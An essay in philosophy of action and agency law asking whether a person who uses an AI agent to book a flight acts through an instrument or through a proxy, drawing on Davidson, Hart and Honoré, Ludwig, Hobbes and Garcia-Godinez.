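# Acting through an instrument and acting through a proxy agent

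## Two ways of getting something done through something else

People get things done by using tools and by asking other people to act for them. Philosophers of action, who study how doing something differs from having it happen, treat these as two different relations. Someone who acts through an instrument, such as a hammer or a spreadsheet, does the whole thing alone. Someone who acts through a proxy agent, such as a lawyer who signs a contract for a client, gets it done through another person, who also acts. Lawyers make a similar distinction, and much of commercial law depends on it. Companies now sell what they call AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, usually at a user's request. It is not obvious whether a person who starts such a program is acting through an instrument or through a proxy agent.

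Ana wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo on a Friday in March. She could go to an airline's website, choose the 10:40 departure, enter her details and click "Pay". She could phone Ben, a travel agent, tell him that she has to be in Oslo by Friday evening for no more than €300, and let him choose the airline and time. Ben would then choose the 10:40 and buy the ticket. Or she could give much the same request to an AI agent, which would compare fares on several sites, then choose and book the 10:40, so that Ana would first see which flight she was on when the ticket reached her inbox. If a friend asked that evening whether she had sorted out her travel, she could truthfully answer "Yes, I've booked the flight" in all three cases.

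AI agents already run errands like Ana's. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, a November 2026 trade-press report in The Paypers, describes how an AI agent from the company Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major international airline within a single conversation. The customer first approved the particular flight and fare, and a payment that did not match the approval would have failed. Ana's AI agent asks for no such approval, so it is closer to the opening example of Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), in which a user asks for two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time" and within an hour finds the whole trip booked and paid for.

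### What it takes to do something

Explaining why one sentence about Ana can be true for different reasons requires a theory of what it is for a person to do something. The usual starting point is the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which reprints his 1971 essay "Agency", Davidson treats actions as events, which happen at a time and place, as storms and collisions do. He asks which events are somebody's actions.

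In Davidson's example, if someone jogs a man's arm and his coffee spills, we may well say that the man spilled it, but the spilling is not his action. If the man instead empties his cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, he does not mean to spill coffee. Spilling it is still his action, because he did it intentionally under another true description, "emptying his cup". Davidson generalizes that a person is the agent of an event if what the person did is intentional under at least one description. An event can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the man is Polonius and there is only one killing.

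Ana's click on "Pay" works the same way. The click is both her buying a seat on the 10:40 and her spending €280. Suppose it is also her taking the last cheap seat, so that a stranger in Porto pays more. Ana bought the seat and spent the money intentionally and knew nothing of the stranger, but raising the stranger's fare is still something she did.

Descriptions of this kind can be extended to include an action's effects. In Davidson's example, a man moves his finger, which flips a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. The man therefore flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the prowler, although he had no idea that anyone was there. Davidson calls this the accordion effect, a name he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The description can be narrowed only as far as the man moving his finger, which he did without doing anything else in order to do it.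 Davidson calls an action described in this way primitive. Ana's primitive action at the website is moving her finger on the mouse.

Davidson's more contentious claim is that booking the flight is not a further action beyond that movement. He gives the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a second action, caused by the movement of her hand, she would have caused herself to kill the king, which makes little sense. Once she has poured the poison, she has nothing left to do. He concludes: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Arthur Danto, one of the philosophers he argues against, held that a basic act such as moving a hand causes the further act of moving a stone, which makes two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry calls the causal theory that Davidson pioneered possibly the most widely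 accepted account of intentional action, but it also reports that some philosophers deny that actions are events at all. Distinguishing instruments from proxies doesn't require taking a side in these disputes, but counting the actions in Ana's errand does.

Davidson discusses how the accordion effect applies when a second person enters the chain only in a footnote. In his example, Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith shoots him intentionally. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, but Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed Clifford. His remark that we only move our bodies and "the rest is up to nature" fits the poison and the light switch well enough, but it does not fit Smith, who had his own reasons for pulling the trigger.

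The same holds for Ana. When she uses the website, everything after her click is up to nature, if nature can include servers and payment networks. When she telephones Ben, part of what follows is up to him. He performs primitive actions of his own, and he could have told her that €300 was hopeless and hung up. With the AI agent, her bodily movements end when she presses Enter on her request. A long chain of events then leads to a ticket, and it is an open question whether that chain is more like the poison's effects or more like Ben's actions.

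### Principal, instrument, proxy agent

"Ana booked the flight" stays true through all these changes partly because of the verb. Ludwig (2017) points out in *Proxy Agency* that many verbs of action apply only if no one else's agency comes between the doer and the result. You cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you. "Book" and "sell" are less restrictive. In Ludwig's example, he gives someone a power of attorney and that person signs the papers at the closing, but it is Ludwig who sells the house. Similarly, after her call to Ben, Ana can say that she booked the flight, but not that she typed in her passport number.

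On 11 November 2026 United (2026) announced that it would bar unauthorized third-party AI agents from its booking channels. It cited exposed account details and unintended purchases, and said that check-in "requires human acknowledgment" that the bags hold no explosives or other banned substances. United thus treats acknowledging as more like buttering than like booking, at least when software would do it. Airlines differ about booking itself. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, Southwest has opened its flight inventory to ChatGPT users.

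The principal is the person or group for whom, or in whose name, something gets done; here, that is Ana. An instrument is anything a person uses to extend their own action, so that the result is their own doing and no one else's act comes in between. The airline's web form is an instrument. A proxy agent, or proxy, is an agent whom a principal has authorized and whose acts, within that authority, count as the principal's doing something. Ben is Ana's proxy. Authorization is the act by which the principal gives a proxy this power. Ana does this on the telephone, but it works only if the airline also accepts that Ben is acting for her. "Intermediary" is a neutral word for whatever is between a principal and a result when it is still undecided whether that thing is an instrument or a proxy.

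Authorization separates Ben from anyone else who happens to get Ana a ticket. Suppose she grumbles about fares to her brother and he buys her a seat as a surprise. Her grumbling caused the purchase, and she ends up with the same seat on the same flight, but she did not buy it. Authorization also has limits, which need not be explicit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100. The agent has the authority to choose the courier, although nobody mentioned that choice, but not to spend $150.

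This kind of discretion limits what the principal does intentionally. Ludwig describes an investor who gives someone power of attorney over his portfolio. The investor buys and sells shares through her and intentionally handles his investments, but he does not intentionally buy the particular shares she picks. Likewise, when Ana books through Ben, she intentionally books a flight to Oslo for under €300. She also books the 10:40 flight, but not intentionally under that description.

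The same is true when Ana goes through the AI agent, but this does not show that the AI agent is a proxy like Ben, because an instrument can also produce a gap between what the principal had in mind and what she got. For example, an airline website might have a button that sells a seat to a random destination. Ana presses it and gets Riga. She has booked a flight to Riga, but she has not intentionally booked a flight to *Riga*, and nobody else has made any choice. With an instrument, chance or mechanism settles the details the principal did not have in mind, whereas a proxy decides them.

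The fact that people say "the AI agent booked it" doesn't settle whether the AI is an agent, because they also say that the ball broke the window. Davidson explains that this is shorthand for saying the ball's movement caused the breakage, which doesn't make the ball an agent.

### Three meanings of "agent"

Calling a product an "agent" does not settle whether its user is acting through an instrument or through a proxy, because the word has at least three established meanings that only partly overlap.

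In philosophy an agent is whoever or whatever acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes a fire, which is active when it burns a log, from ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird, which act in a sense that the fire does not. It distinguishes both from what human beings do intentionally, such as protesting an injustice or knitting a sweater. Whether animals can also act intentionally is disputed. An agent in this sense need not be working for anyone, so Ana is an agent when she fills in the web form for herself.

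In law an agent always acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes loyalty to the principal. The relationship arises when the principal shows assent to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal* instruction, for jurors in the federal courts of the western United States, defines an agent more plainly as a person who performs services for another under an agreement and subject to the other's control. Ben is an agent in this sense as long as he has agreed to act for Ana on her instructions, but Ana is not one when she uses the website herself. A company can be an agent, but Kleinberger's (2011) textbook excludes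 machines and computer programs, even those that serve as intermediaries.

Computer scientists use "agent" for a kind of program, though Riedl and Desai note that they have no single agreed use of the word. Their own working definition is an artificial entity that acts according to an objective function (a measure of how well it is doing) to change the state of its environment. It takes in information, produces an output that may alter the environment, takes in the result, and repeats. This definition mentions neither a principal nor consent. A thermostat that reads a room's temperature and switches the boiler on and off arguably meets it, though few people would say the thermostat had agreed to anything.

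Desai and Riedl draw the contrast in nearly the terms defined above. They write that agents in computing are tools or instruments that augment our capacity, whereas agency in law extends the principal's legal personality. The shared word hides this difference, and sales language makes it harder to see. They quote Sierra, a company that sells such software, as saying that applications help customers do the work, while agents "get the work done for you". That is a fair description of the line between an instrument and a proxy, and with the words "for you" Sierra presents its product as a proxy.

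The label is also no evidence that an AI agent can't act. An AI agent might satisfy some or all of the philosopher's conditions for acting, whatever its makers call it and whatever legal textbooks exclude. Desai and Riedl also hold that software lacks agency altogether, but that is a claim about what programs are like and needs a separate argument.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose one could settle whether Ana's AI agent is an instrument or a proxy. Three questions would then become easier to answer.

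If the AI agent is an instrument, Ana booked the flight in the same way as on the website, however little she knew about the 10:40. If it is a proxy, she booked the flight because the agent's act counts as hers, and one then has to explain how a program could perform acts that count as someone else's.

Two agents acted in the case with Ben, and only one in the case with the web form. The number does not depend only on who was in charge. If the Stanford Encyclopedia entry is right, a cat acts without being anybody's proxy, so a second agent might be involved in Ana's errand even though she never authorized anyone.

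The two ways differ in who must answer for the result and what excuses they have. If Ben buys Ana a ticket for the wrong Friday, she can blame him, and he can reply that she mumbled the date. If she makes the same mistake on a website, her only excuses are that she misread the calendar or that the form was faulty. If an AI agent makes the mistake, the kind of intermediary it is determines which of these excuses Ana has and whether anyone can offer excuses in return, as Ben could.

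## What it is to act through an instrument

Ana hammers a nail into her wall to hang a picture. She intends the nail to be in the wall, the hammer's working is part of how she brings that about, and no other agent's choice comes between her swing and the nail. A person acts through an instrument when all three of these conditions hold. They also hold for the airline's web form, although it has many more parts than a hammer.

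The condition about intention rules out some things that people do. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button, thinking it will summon a steward with a cup of tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. On Davidson's account the officer sank the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. But he did not use the torpedo to sink it, because he wasn't trying to sink anything. Another of Davidson's officers aims at what he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. That officer did use the torpedo as an instrument, because he meant to sink the ship in his sights and did, though he had its name wrong. So the user has to intend the result under some description, but not under every true description of it.

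Wanting a result and getting it isn't enough either, because the user has to get it through the thing's working. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, discusses a man who recommends a cruise to the uncle whose money he expects to inherit, hoping that the ship will sink. It does sink, but according to the article, no one could realistically see his advice as part of a project of killing the uncle. The ship was not his instrument, because nothing he did made it sink.

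Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer whose views the article examines, imagined a harder case, in which a poisoned pill sticks in the victim's windpipe and suffocates him before the poison can act. Williams thought that the poisoner would not be guilty of murder. A reviewer replied that a court had counted it as murder when a man kicked someone, meaning to kill him, and the victim choked on brandy that a doctor gave him. Whoever is right about the verdict, the poisoner killed with the pill, by luck, and not with the poison. How closely the thing must work as the user planned is a matter of degree.

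### Distance, delay and ignorance

If Ana opens her garage door from the street with a remote control, she has opened it just as much as if she had pulled the handle. She can also set a timer so that her boiler comes on at six the next morning. She may be asleep or on a plane by then, but she is still the one who heats the flat.

Delay does create a puzzle about when she did it. Davidson asks whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. Davidson later gave up his original answer, but on either answer it was Odysseus who slew him.

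A timer also gives other people a chance to interfere. Suppose that Ana's neighbour has a key, hears the boiler start, and does nothing. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the view that an omission can cause an outcome but cannot relieve another agent of causal responsibility for it. On that view, Ana is still causally responsible for heating the flat. Now suppose that a caretaker had the job of checking the boiler but stayed in bed while it overheated. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers (2018) reports experiments in which people readily identified an omission as the cause of an outcome when it violated a norm. The caretaker may also be a cause of the damage, but Ana still turned the heating on.

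Traps show that the condition about other agents' choices needs more careful wording. Suppose a landowner digs a pit, covers it with branches and goes home, and two nights later a poacher falls in. The landowner did not know who would come, or when, or whether anyone would, but he caught the poacher with the pit. Yet the poacher chose to walk that way, so another agent's choice came between the digging and the fall. If any such choice disqualified an instrument, nobody could use a trap to catch a person. But the poacher did not choose to fall. If he had seen the pit and jumped in for a bet, the fall would have been his own doing. The condition must therefore be that no other agent's free and informed choice comes between what the user does and the result.

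A pilot who sets a heading on an autopilot holds that heading by means of the device, even though she neither orders nor notices its many small corrections for the wind. People know just as little about their own bodily movements. Davidson points out that hardly anyone who ties a shoelace could describe how their fingers move. They know the movement only as whatever their fingers have to do to tie the lace, and for Davidson that is enough to make it something they do intentionally. The pilot knows the corrections in much the same way, as whatever it takes to stay on course.

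An autopilot, unlike a hammer, reacts to its surroundings, but its reactions are not choices. Its corrections all serve the heading the pilot set, and it has no preference for any other. Whether AI agents make choices is harder to judge, for reasons that need a separate section.

### Stretching a description

The accordion effect lets us describe turning a dial as "heating the flat". *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner 2013) retells Feinberg's original example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Paul caused it, or simply that Peter killed Paul.

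Feinberg and Davidson do not mean quite the same thing by the accordion effect. For Feinberg, it requires a verb that includes causing in its meaning, such as "kill". If a driver runs a stop light and causes an accident, Feinberg's accordion effect does not apply, because English has no verb "to accident". Davidson does not require such a verb, because he holds that agents cause whatever their actions cause. Michael Bratman found Feinberg's dependence on vocabulary artificial. Fockner replies that Feinberg was working in the opposite direction, from sentences about doing to sentences about causing. On this reading, Feinberg wanted to show that sentences about what people do are often disguised sentences about what they cause, and so assign responsibility. He needed verbs like "kill" because only they disguise a causal claim in this way.

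Davidson's version is more useful for instruments, and he restricts it to agents. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, Jones broke the window. We do not say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was also a cause of the breakage. Davidson takes this as a mark of agency. We can describe what the user did in terms of the effects of using the instrument, but we do not count those effects as the instrument's actions.

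### When another person chooses

A description of an action cannot expand without limit. The best-known limit comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. In one of their examples, which Summers recounts, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames have almost died when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that B's act displaces A's as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, we would trace the fire back to A. Their general principle is that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection between an earlier event and the outcome if the person acting means to exploit a situation that the event created. Their wording covers omissions as well as acts, so it conflicts with the view that an omission never intervenes.

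The words "free" and "informed" matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that we naturally say people who coerce or deceive others cause what those others do, but we don't say this of everyone who influences another person. This is why a deceived helper can look like an instrument.

Hart and Honoré had no evidence beyond their own sense of how people talk, and critics, notably the lawyer Jane Stapleton, attacked them for it. Summers answers with psychology experiments. In one, participants considered versions of the forest fire and gave a person who fanned the flames more causal importance than a wind that did the same. This supports Hart and Honoré's contrast, but a higher score for B does not show that people stop regarding A as a cause. Such judgements also depend on more than who chose what. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and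 an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, which leaves her without one when she needs it. Only the assistant has permission. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant. Both had chosen freely, so the difference must come from the broken rule.

The English courts have adopted the principle but have had trouble applying it. In the Field case, the defendant secretly drugged a man, who had left him something in his will, for months to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening Field encouraged him to drink a lot of whisky, and the alcohol and a sedative together killed him. The question was whether the whisky was Field's instrument. The trial judge told the jury that giving the drink could count as a cause of death unless the man knew that Field meant it to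 kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* agrees that Field caused the death but rejects this reasoning, since the man knew he was drinking whisky. It prefers Feinberg's comparison of provoking someone to act with pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, the act comes mostly from the second person's own character, but if it takes a very hard pull, the act belongs to the first person as well. Field had spent months giving his victim reasons to drink, so on this account the victim's choice was not fully his own, and whether the whisky was an instrument is a matter of degree.

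The case of Wallace illustrates the difference between causing a death and killing with an instrument. Wallace poured acid over a former lover as he slept, meaning to disfigure him. After many months of constant pain, he requested and received euthanasia from doctors in Belgium. The trial judge stopped the murder charge, but the Court of Appeal sent it to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that she did cause the death, because only an overwhelming stimulus could have led such a resilient man to choose euthanasia.

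One can accept this argument and still deny that she killed him with the acid. She did not intend his death, and he and his doctors made considered decisions before it happened. A person can sometimes be causally responsible for the results of someone else's choice, even though her use of an instrument ended before that choice. This does not imply that the other person is her proxy. *Proxy Responsibility* argues that someone who orders a killing does not kill by proxy, because nobody can authorize a crime.

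### Buttering toast

Ludwig draws a similar line within language when he points out that verbs like "butter" leave no room for anyone else's agency. Such verbs require what he calls "direct causation", which he contrasts with a broader sense in which a person is an agent of any event that something they do causes. If Ana asks her brother to butter her toast, she is an agent of the buttering only in the broad sense. His point suggests a test using the word "with". "Ana buttered the toast with a knife" means that she used the knife, but "Ana buttered the toast with her brother" means that they did it together.

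Suppose Ana tells her kitchen robot to butter two slices of toast and goes to have a shower. Most people would probably say that the robot buttered the toast and Ana didn't. That might seem to show that the robot's agency has intervened, as her brother's would have if she had asked him.

But the verb might also be unsuitable because the person is too little involved. Suppose a café cook uses a machine that butters a slice of bread with a roller each time she pulls a lever. It sounds fine to say that she buttered forty slices. Suppose we then add a motor, a conveyor belt and a stack of bread, and she leaves the room. At some point it starts to sound wrong to say that she buttered the slices, although no new agent is involved. "Butter" seems to require some personal involvement as well as the absence of other agents. "Walk" seems to as well, since taking the lift upstairs isn't walking there,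 even though a lift is not an agent.

A "no" from Ludwig's test is therefore weak evidence that a device is an agent. A "yes" is more informative if the verb excludes other agents. If people came to say without hesitation that Ana had buttered the toast with her robot, they would be treating the robot as an instrument, though they could be wrong about what it is. With a more permissive verb, a "yes" is uninformative, because "Ana gave her guests breakfast" is true whether a robot, a brother or a caterer made it.

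### Dice, lotteries and trading programs

Some instruments are useful because nobody can predict what they will do. Ana rolls a die to settle which of six friends will pay for dinner, and it comes up with Marta's number. As with the ticket to Riga, she intentionally picked someone at random, but not Marta in particular. When a lottery operator starts the machine, he intentionally draws six numbers, but he does not intentionally draw 17 unless he is cheating.

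A trading program need not contain any randomness. Suppose one buys every share that falls by 5 percent in a day. Anyone with the day's prices could work out its purchases by hand. The investor who switched it on doesn't have those prices, and she later discovers she owns part of a shipping company. Like Ludwig's investor, she did not intentionally buy those particular shares, but the purchase followed from a rule she adopted, not from a proxy's decision.

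Something can be an instrument even if it is unlikely to produce the result its user is aiming at. A man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his enemy has a one in six chance of killing him. If the enemy dies, the man has killed him with the revolver. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why courts usually hold people responsible for harm they intended, even when no one could have foreseen how it came about. The requirement that harm be foreseeable protects people who had no reason to hold back, but someone who is trying to bring about a crime already has a reason. The article allows that a path to the result might be so improbable that even this person escapes responsibility.

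A device can be so unpredictable that it stops being an instrument. Suppose Ana presses a button marked "Surprise me", which might order a pizza or set fire to the curtains, and the curtains burn. In Davidson's sense she burned them, because she pressed the button intentionally. But at most she intended that something surprising should happen, which is so vague that it hardly counts as intending a result. As far as the curtains are concerned, the button is like the one that the officer took for a bell. It is no longer an instrument because Ana's intention didn't extend to burning them, even though no second agent was involved.

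Hart and Honoré's theory leads to the same conclusion. It has one principle about choice and another about abnormal events, such as a lightning strike, which can also count as the cause of what follows. An erratic machine falls under the second. Predictability does not stop an act from being a choice. Ben would still be choosing even if he booked the cheapest flight so reliably that Ana could bet on it. Summers cites further experiments in which people preferred voluntary causes to physical ones even when both were equally likely to produce the outcome.

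Feinberg gives predictability more weight. He holds that the more predictable a person's act was, the less it breaks the causal connection with what came before. If the same is true of machines, a wildly erratic one might relieve its user of some responsibility for the result. But a freak storm can do that too, so the machine's behaviour would count as an accident, not the act of another agent.

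## What it is to act through a proxy agent

When Ben buys Ana's ticket, his own free and informed choice comes between her phone call and the result, so she has not used him as an instrument. Yet the purchase is hers, since she owes the fare and the airline owes her a seat. A theory of proxy agency has to explain how something one person freely does can count as another person's action.

### Authors and actors

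The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes discussed this question in his seventeenth-century book *Leviathan*, in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He borrowed his terms from the theatre. An attorney or deputy is an "actor" because he represents someone else's words and deeds, as a player does on the stage. The "author" is the person who owns those words and deeds. Hobbes compares this to owning property: just as an owner has a right to possess his goods, an author has a right to do certain things, which Hobbes calls "authority". An actor acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person who holds that right.

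An agreement that an actor makes by authority binds the author as if the author had made it himself, though only "so far-forth as is in their Commission, but no farther". Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so at his own risk. If Ben told the airline that he was buying for Ana when she had never called him, Hobbes would hold that the agreement bound only Ben, since it had no other author.

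This settles who has to honour a deal, but not in what sense the author has done anything. Hobbes also counts a surety as a conditional author, who undertakes to do what another person has promised if that person fails to. But a woman who guarantees her brother's loan may end up owing what he owes without having borrowed any money, through him or otherwise. Ana has done more than take on a debt, because she has bought a ticket.

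### How a spokesperson's words become an announcement

Ludwig tries to explain that further step, starting with the simplest case, in which a group appoints a spokesperson by consensus and gives her a message. Suppose the tenants in Ana's building all agree to refuse a rent increase and choose a neighbour, Inês, to tell the landlord. They thereby authorize both a person and a message. The landlord and the tenants must also understand, at least tacitly, that they will all treat what the chosen speaker says in that role as coming from the tenants. Inês then delivers the message in circumstances that let the landlord recognize the role she is speaking in. Her words now count as the tenants' announcement, and through them the tenants commit themselves to the landlord.

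The tenants' announcement fails if any part is missing. If they had never chosen Inês, she would only be giving the landlord her opinion. If she mentions their refusal over a drink and he takes it for gossip, they still have not announced anything. If she delivers the message properly but adds that he is a crook, only she has insulted him.

Ludwig uses the philosopher John Searle's idea of a status function to explain how people can turn one person's words into a group's act merely by accepting an arrangement. A status function is a function that something can serve in people's dealings only because they collectively accept that it does. This is how a piece of paper can be a $20 bill and a piece of wood can be the king in a game of chess. Inês's words have a status function too, as the means by which the tenants commit themselves. Her position is what Ludwig calls a status role, a function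 that people assign to an agent who has to exercise her own agency to fulfil it. Judges, professors and spokespeople accept their roles, whereas captors can impose the status of prisoner of war on someone who doesn't accept it.

The tenants' contribution therefore differs from that of someone who merely gets Inês to speak. Her brother could provoke her into shouting at the landlord, but the shouting would not be his. Ludwig distinguishes a causal agent of something from a constitutive agent of it, whose action is part of what the thing consists in. Painting a wall blue is colouring it, rather than causing a separate event of colouring. A person standing in a ring of people around a house is likewise a constitutive agent of surrounding it. The tenants' authorization is part of what makes Inês's words an announcement by them, even if they were all at work when she spoke.

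We often use the same verb for what the proxy does and what the principal does, which tends to hide the difference between them. The difference is easier to see when there are two verbs. In Ludwig's examples, the Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States enters into it, and an attorney files the papers while the client files for bankruptcy. Likewise, "Ben booked the flight" and "Ana booked the flight" can both be true, because Ben carried out the last step of the transaction and Ana, by authorizing him, made it her transaction.

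### Discretion, chains and late joiners

Most proxies do more than recite a message. In Ludwig's example, an investor's proxy picks the shares herself, and the investor still buys them, though he never had those shares in mind. His authorization allows her signature to transfer shares to him, whether or not he has heard of the company.

The same happens in groups. If a club leaves hiring to its president and she hires John Smith, the club has hired John Smith, although the members share no intention to hire him in particular. According to Ludwig, saying that the club hired him intentionally can only mean that the club intentionally hired staff, or that the right officer of the club intentionally hired Smith. A group can therefore do things that most of its members know nothing about. When President Truman issued an order desegregating the American armed forces, the United States desegregated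 them, whether or not most Americans knew about the order.

Proxies can also appoint further proxies. Ana may have called a travel agency and authorized it to act for her, and the agency then gave Ben, whom she had never heard of, the job of dealing with her. Ludwig holds that a principal, however causally remote, is still a constitutive agent of what the last proxy in the chain does, because every later appointment rests on the first. Whether a proxy may pass on his power depends on the terms on which he received it. Garcia-Godinez notes in *Proxy Responsibility* that a trade union may let its steward bring in a consulting company to run a survey, and that a principal can also forbid this.

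Some verbs that describe what a proxy does don't apply to the person he acts for. Citizens act through their legislators, but Ludwig points out that they do not vote on legislation when the legislators do, and nobody makes an arrest by having a police officer make one. These verbs apply only to what the proxy himself does. So even when a proxy acts for Ana and within his authority, "Ana didn't do that" can be true under some descriptions of what he did.

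A person who joins an organization long after its founding presents a more serious difficulty. She took no part in appointing its directors, so it is not obvious how she can be an agent of what they do in its name. Ludwig wants every member of a group to be an agent of what it does. If some were not, the group's agency might seem independent of its members' agency.

He has two replies. The more ambitious is that joining is itself a way of authorizing. A newcomer who joins accepts the organization's structure and the powers that go with each post, much as people accept a contract without reading the fine print. The more modest reply is that, even if some members contribute nothing, it follows only that a network of roles allows some people to represent the rest. Every step in creating and maintaining those roles is still the act of an individual, so we need not suppose that the organization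 is an additional agent.

The fine-print comparison is convincing for a chess club or an employer, but much less so for a citizen who was born into a state and never agreed to anything. Ludwig acknowledges that coerced members and people who only go through the motions need separate treatment. For them we have to rely on the modest reply, which preserves the claim that the state acted through its officials but doesn't show that every citizen acted too.

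### What the principal hands over

Ludwig concentrates on how people accept a proxy's acts as the principal's. Garcia-Godinez builds on this and argues that the principal gives the proxy a normative power, meaning a capacity to change what people owe or are entitled to. He distinguishes this from permission, which lifts a restriction, as when Ana lets a neighbour sit in her garden. If she authorizes a solicitor to sell the garden, the solicitor can change who owns it, which the neighbour cannot do.

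Garcia-Godinez holds that nobody can hand over a power they lack. Someone who does not own a house, for example, cannot authorize an estate agent to sell it. This requirement is close to Hobbes's view of authority as a right that belongs first to the author. Garcia-Godinez allows that the rules that determine who has which powers can come from morality, a game or a social practice as well as from law, so one friend can authorize another to accept a dinner invitation for her.

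Both parties must also accept their roles, and this gives each their own reason to act. A company may use a spokesperson because it would be impractical to send out the shareholders, while she speaks because she accepted the role and with it an obligation to carry out what the company authorized. The two intend the same authorized action for different reasons. The company need not intend the details of how she does it, and she need not have intended her appointment.

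Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy's obligation to carry out the task does not include a duty to serve the principal's best interests. His proxies therefore differ from agents in the American legal sense, who owe their principals loyalty. If a client tells a broker to sell a painting for a tenth of its value, the broker might breach a duty as a legal agent by saying nothing about the price, but on this view he is still a proxy when he sells it.

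The principal is the author of what the proxy does only if the principal authorized the proxy and the proxy stayed within that authority. Suppose a company authorizes a spokesperson to announce a new policy but does not specify the words, and she uses derogatory language. Garcia-Godinez says that the company has announced a new policy but may not be the author of that particular announcement.

As in the investor's case, the principal did something under a general description. But the investor had left the choice of shares to his proxy, whereas the company left its spokesperson a choice of words that presumably did not extend to insults. A proxy's unexpected choice is therefore the principal's act if and only if it is within her authority. When it is beyond her authority, Garcia-Godinez makes the proxy the author, and she has a duty to compensate for the damage.

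Edlich and Vandieken say in *Acting on Behalf of Another* that a representative "normatively replaces" the principal within a certain domain. Some of the principal's claims, duties and powers pass to the representative, who can act on them while the principal cannot. The principal remains their primary holder, and the representative's standing derives from hers. One of their examples is proxy voting, in which a member who gives her vote to a proxy for a meeting cannot also cast it herself. Duties can pass too. A spokesperson, for example, takes over the job of answering questions and may refuse to answer some.

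To show what replacement adds, they compare it with standing up for someone. In one of their cases, a student leaves her laptop in a seminar room and a man tries to steal it. Her classmates stop him and demand that he apologize to her. The classmates are acting on her claim, but they have not taken her place. They could not accept the apology for her, and when she comes back she can make the same demand alongside them. If they had been her representatives, the thief would have faced only one party.

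A principal doesn't always lose the power she passes on to a proxy. Ana could have hung up after talking to Ben, found a cheap fare and bought it herself. Edlich and Vandieken go too far if they mean that the principal always loses this power. They say that a client whose lawyer manages her property or negotiates for her must withdraw the lawyer's authority before she can do those things herself, though they concede that the person represented sometimes keeps some of her power. The principal seems to be excluded only when just one person can do the thing, such as cast a single vote, or when the arrangement provides for it. In general, the proxy uses the principal's powers and not his own, which is why the airline owes the seat to Ana.

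Their account also explains why a proxy can do the job badly and still bind the principal. If a lawyer has authority to sign contracts for a client and signs a foolish one, the contract stands, even if everybody later agrees that she should not have signed it. If she has authority to sign only one specific agreement and signs another, she deserves blame and her signature does not commit the client.

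### Guardians

Suppose a court appoints a guardian to manage the money a child has inherited, and the guardian sells some shares. Ludwig denies that she is the child's proxy, because the child did not authorize her, even indirectly. The case still has nearly all the features of the spokesperson case, since the buyer accepts that she is acting officially for the child and the sale transfers the shares.

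Ludwig finds support for this in the way people talk. He sold his house when his proxy signed the papers, but when a guardian sells a child's shares, we say she acted for the child, not that the child sold shares. Ludwig concludes that every proxy acts in the principal's name, but not everyone who acts in another's name is a proxy. Hobbes held a similar view. He allowed that guardians could represent children and people without the use of reason, as an overseer could represent a bridge, but none of those represented could be an author. A child might become one later, on reaching the age of reason and judging that the guardian had acted reasonably.

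It matters less who selects the proxy. If a club asks an outside body to choose its treasurer, the treasurer is still the club's proxy, because the club gave that body the power to choose. The child gave nobody any power, so nobody's authority to act for her comes from her.

Edlich and Vandieken, by contrast, class parents as representatives of their young children. They require only that the norms in force make the representation legitimate, and the represented person's authorization is one way among others to meet that condition. This need not contradict Ludwig, since representation may be a wider category than proxy agency. But their approach has trouble with societies in which husbands could sign contracts for their wives without asking them. They leave open whether those husbands really represented their wives or were only taken to. Ludwig's requirement gives a clear answer to the narrower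 question of whether a wife made the contract through her husband. If she had not authorized him to sign, she did not, even if the contract bound her.

### "Through" and "by means of"

Garcia-Godinez says that one acts *through* a proxy, not *by means of* one. "Through" suggests that something goes in and something comes out. The principal's authorization goes in, the action comes out, and the proxy connects them by exercising his own agency. "By means of" conveys only that something is used as an instrument, as when Alessandro shows someone where he lives by means of a map.

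Ordinary English usage does not follow this rule, since people book through websites and look through telescopes. The substantive claim is that proxies are not mere instruments, because they decide for themselves and act for their own reasons. Garcia-Godinez makes this claim partly against the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward, who holds that when one person has promised to follow another's orders, the purpose of the person giving the orders can carry over into what the other does. Garcia-Godinez thinks this describes a master and a servant, whereas a proxy has accepted a role and can therefore be asked to explain what he did in it.

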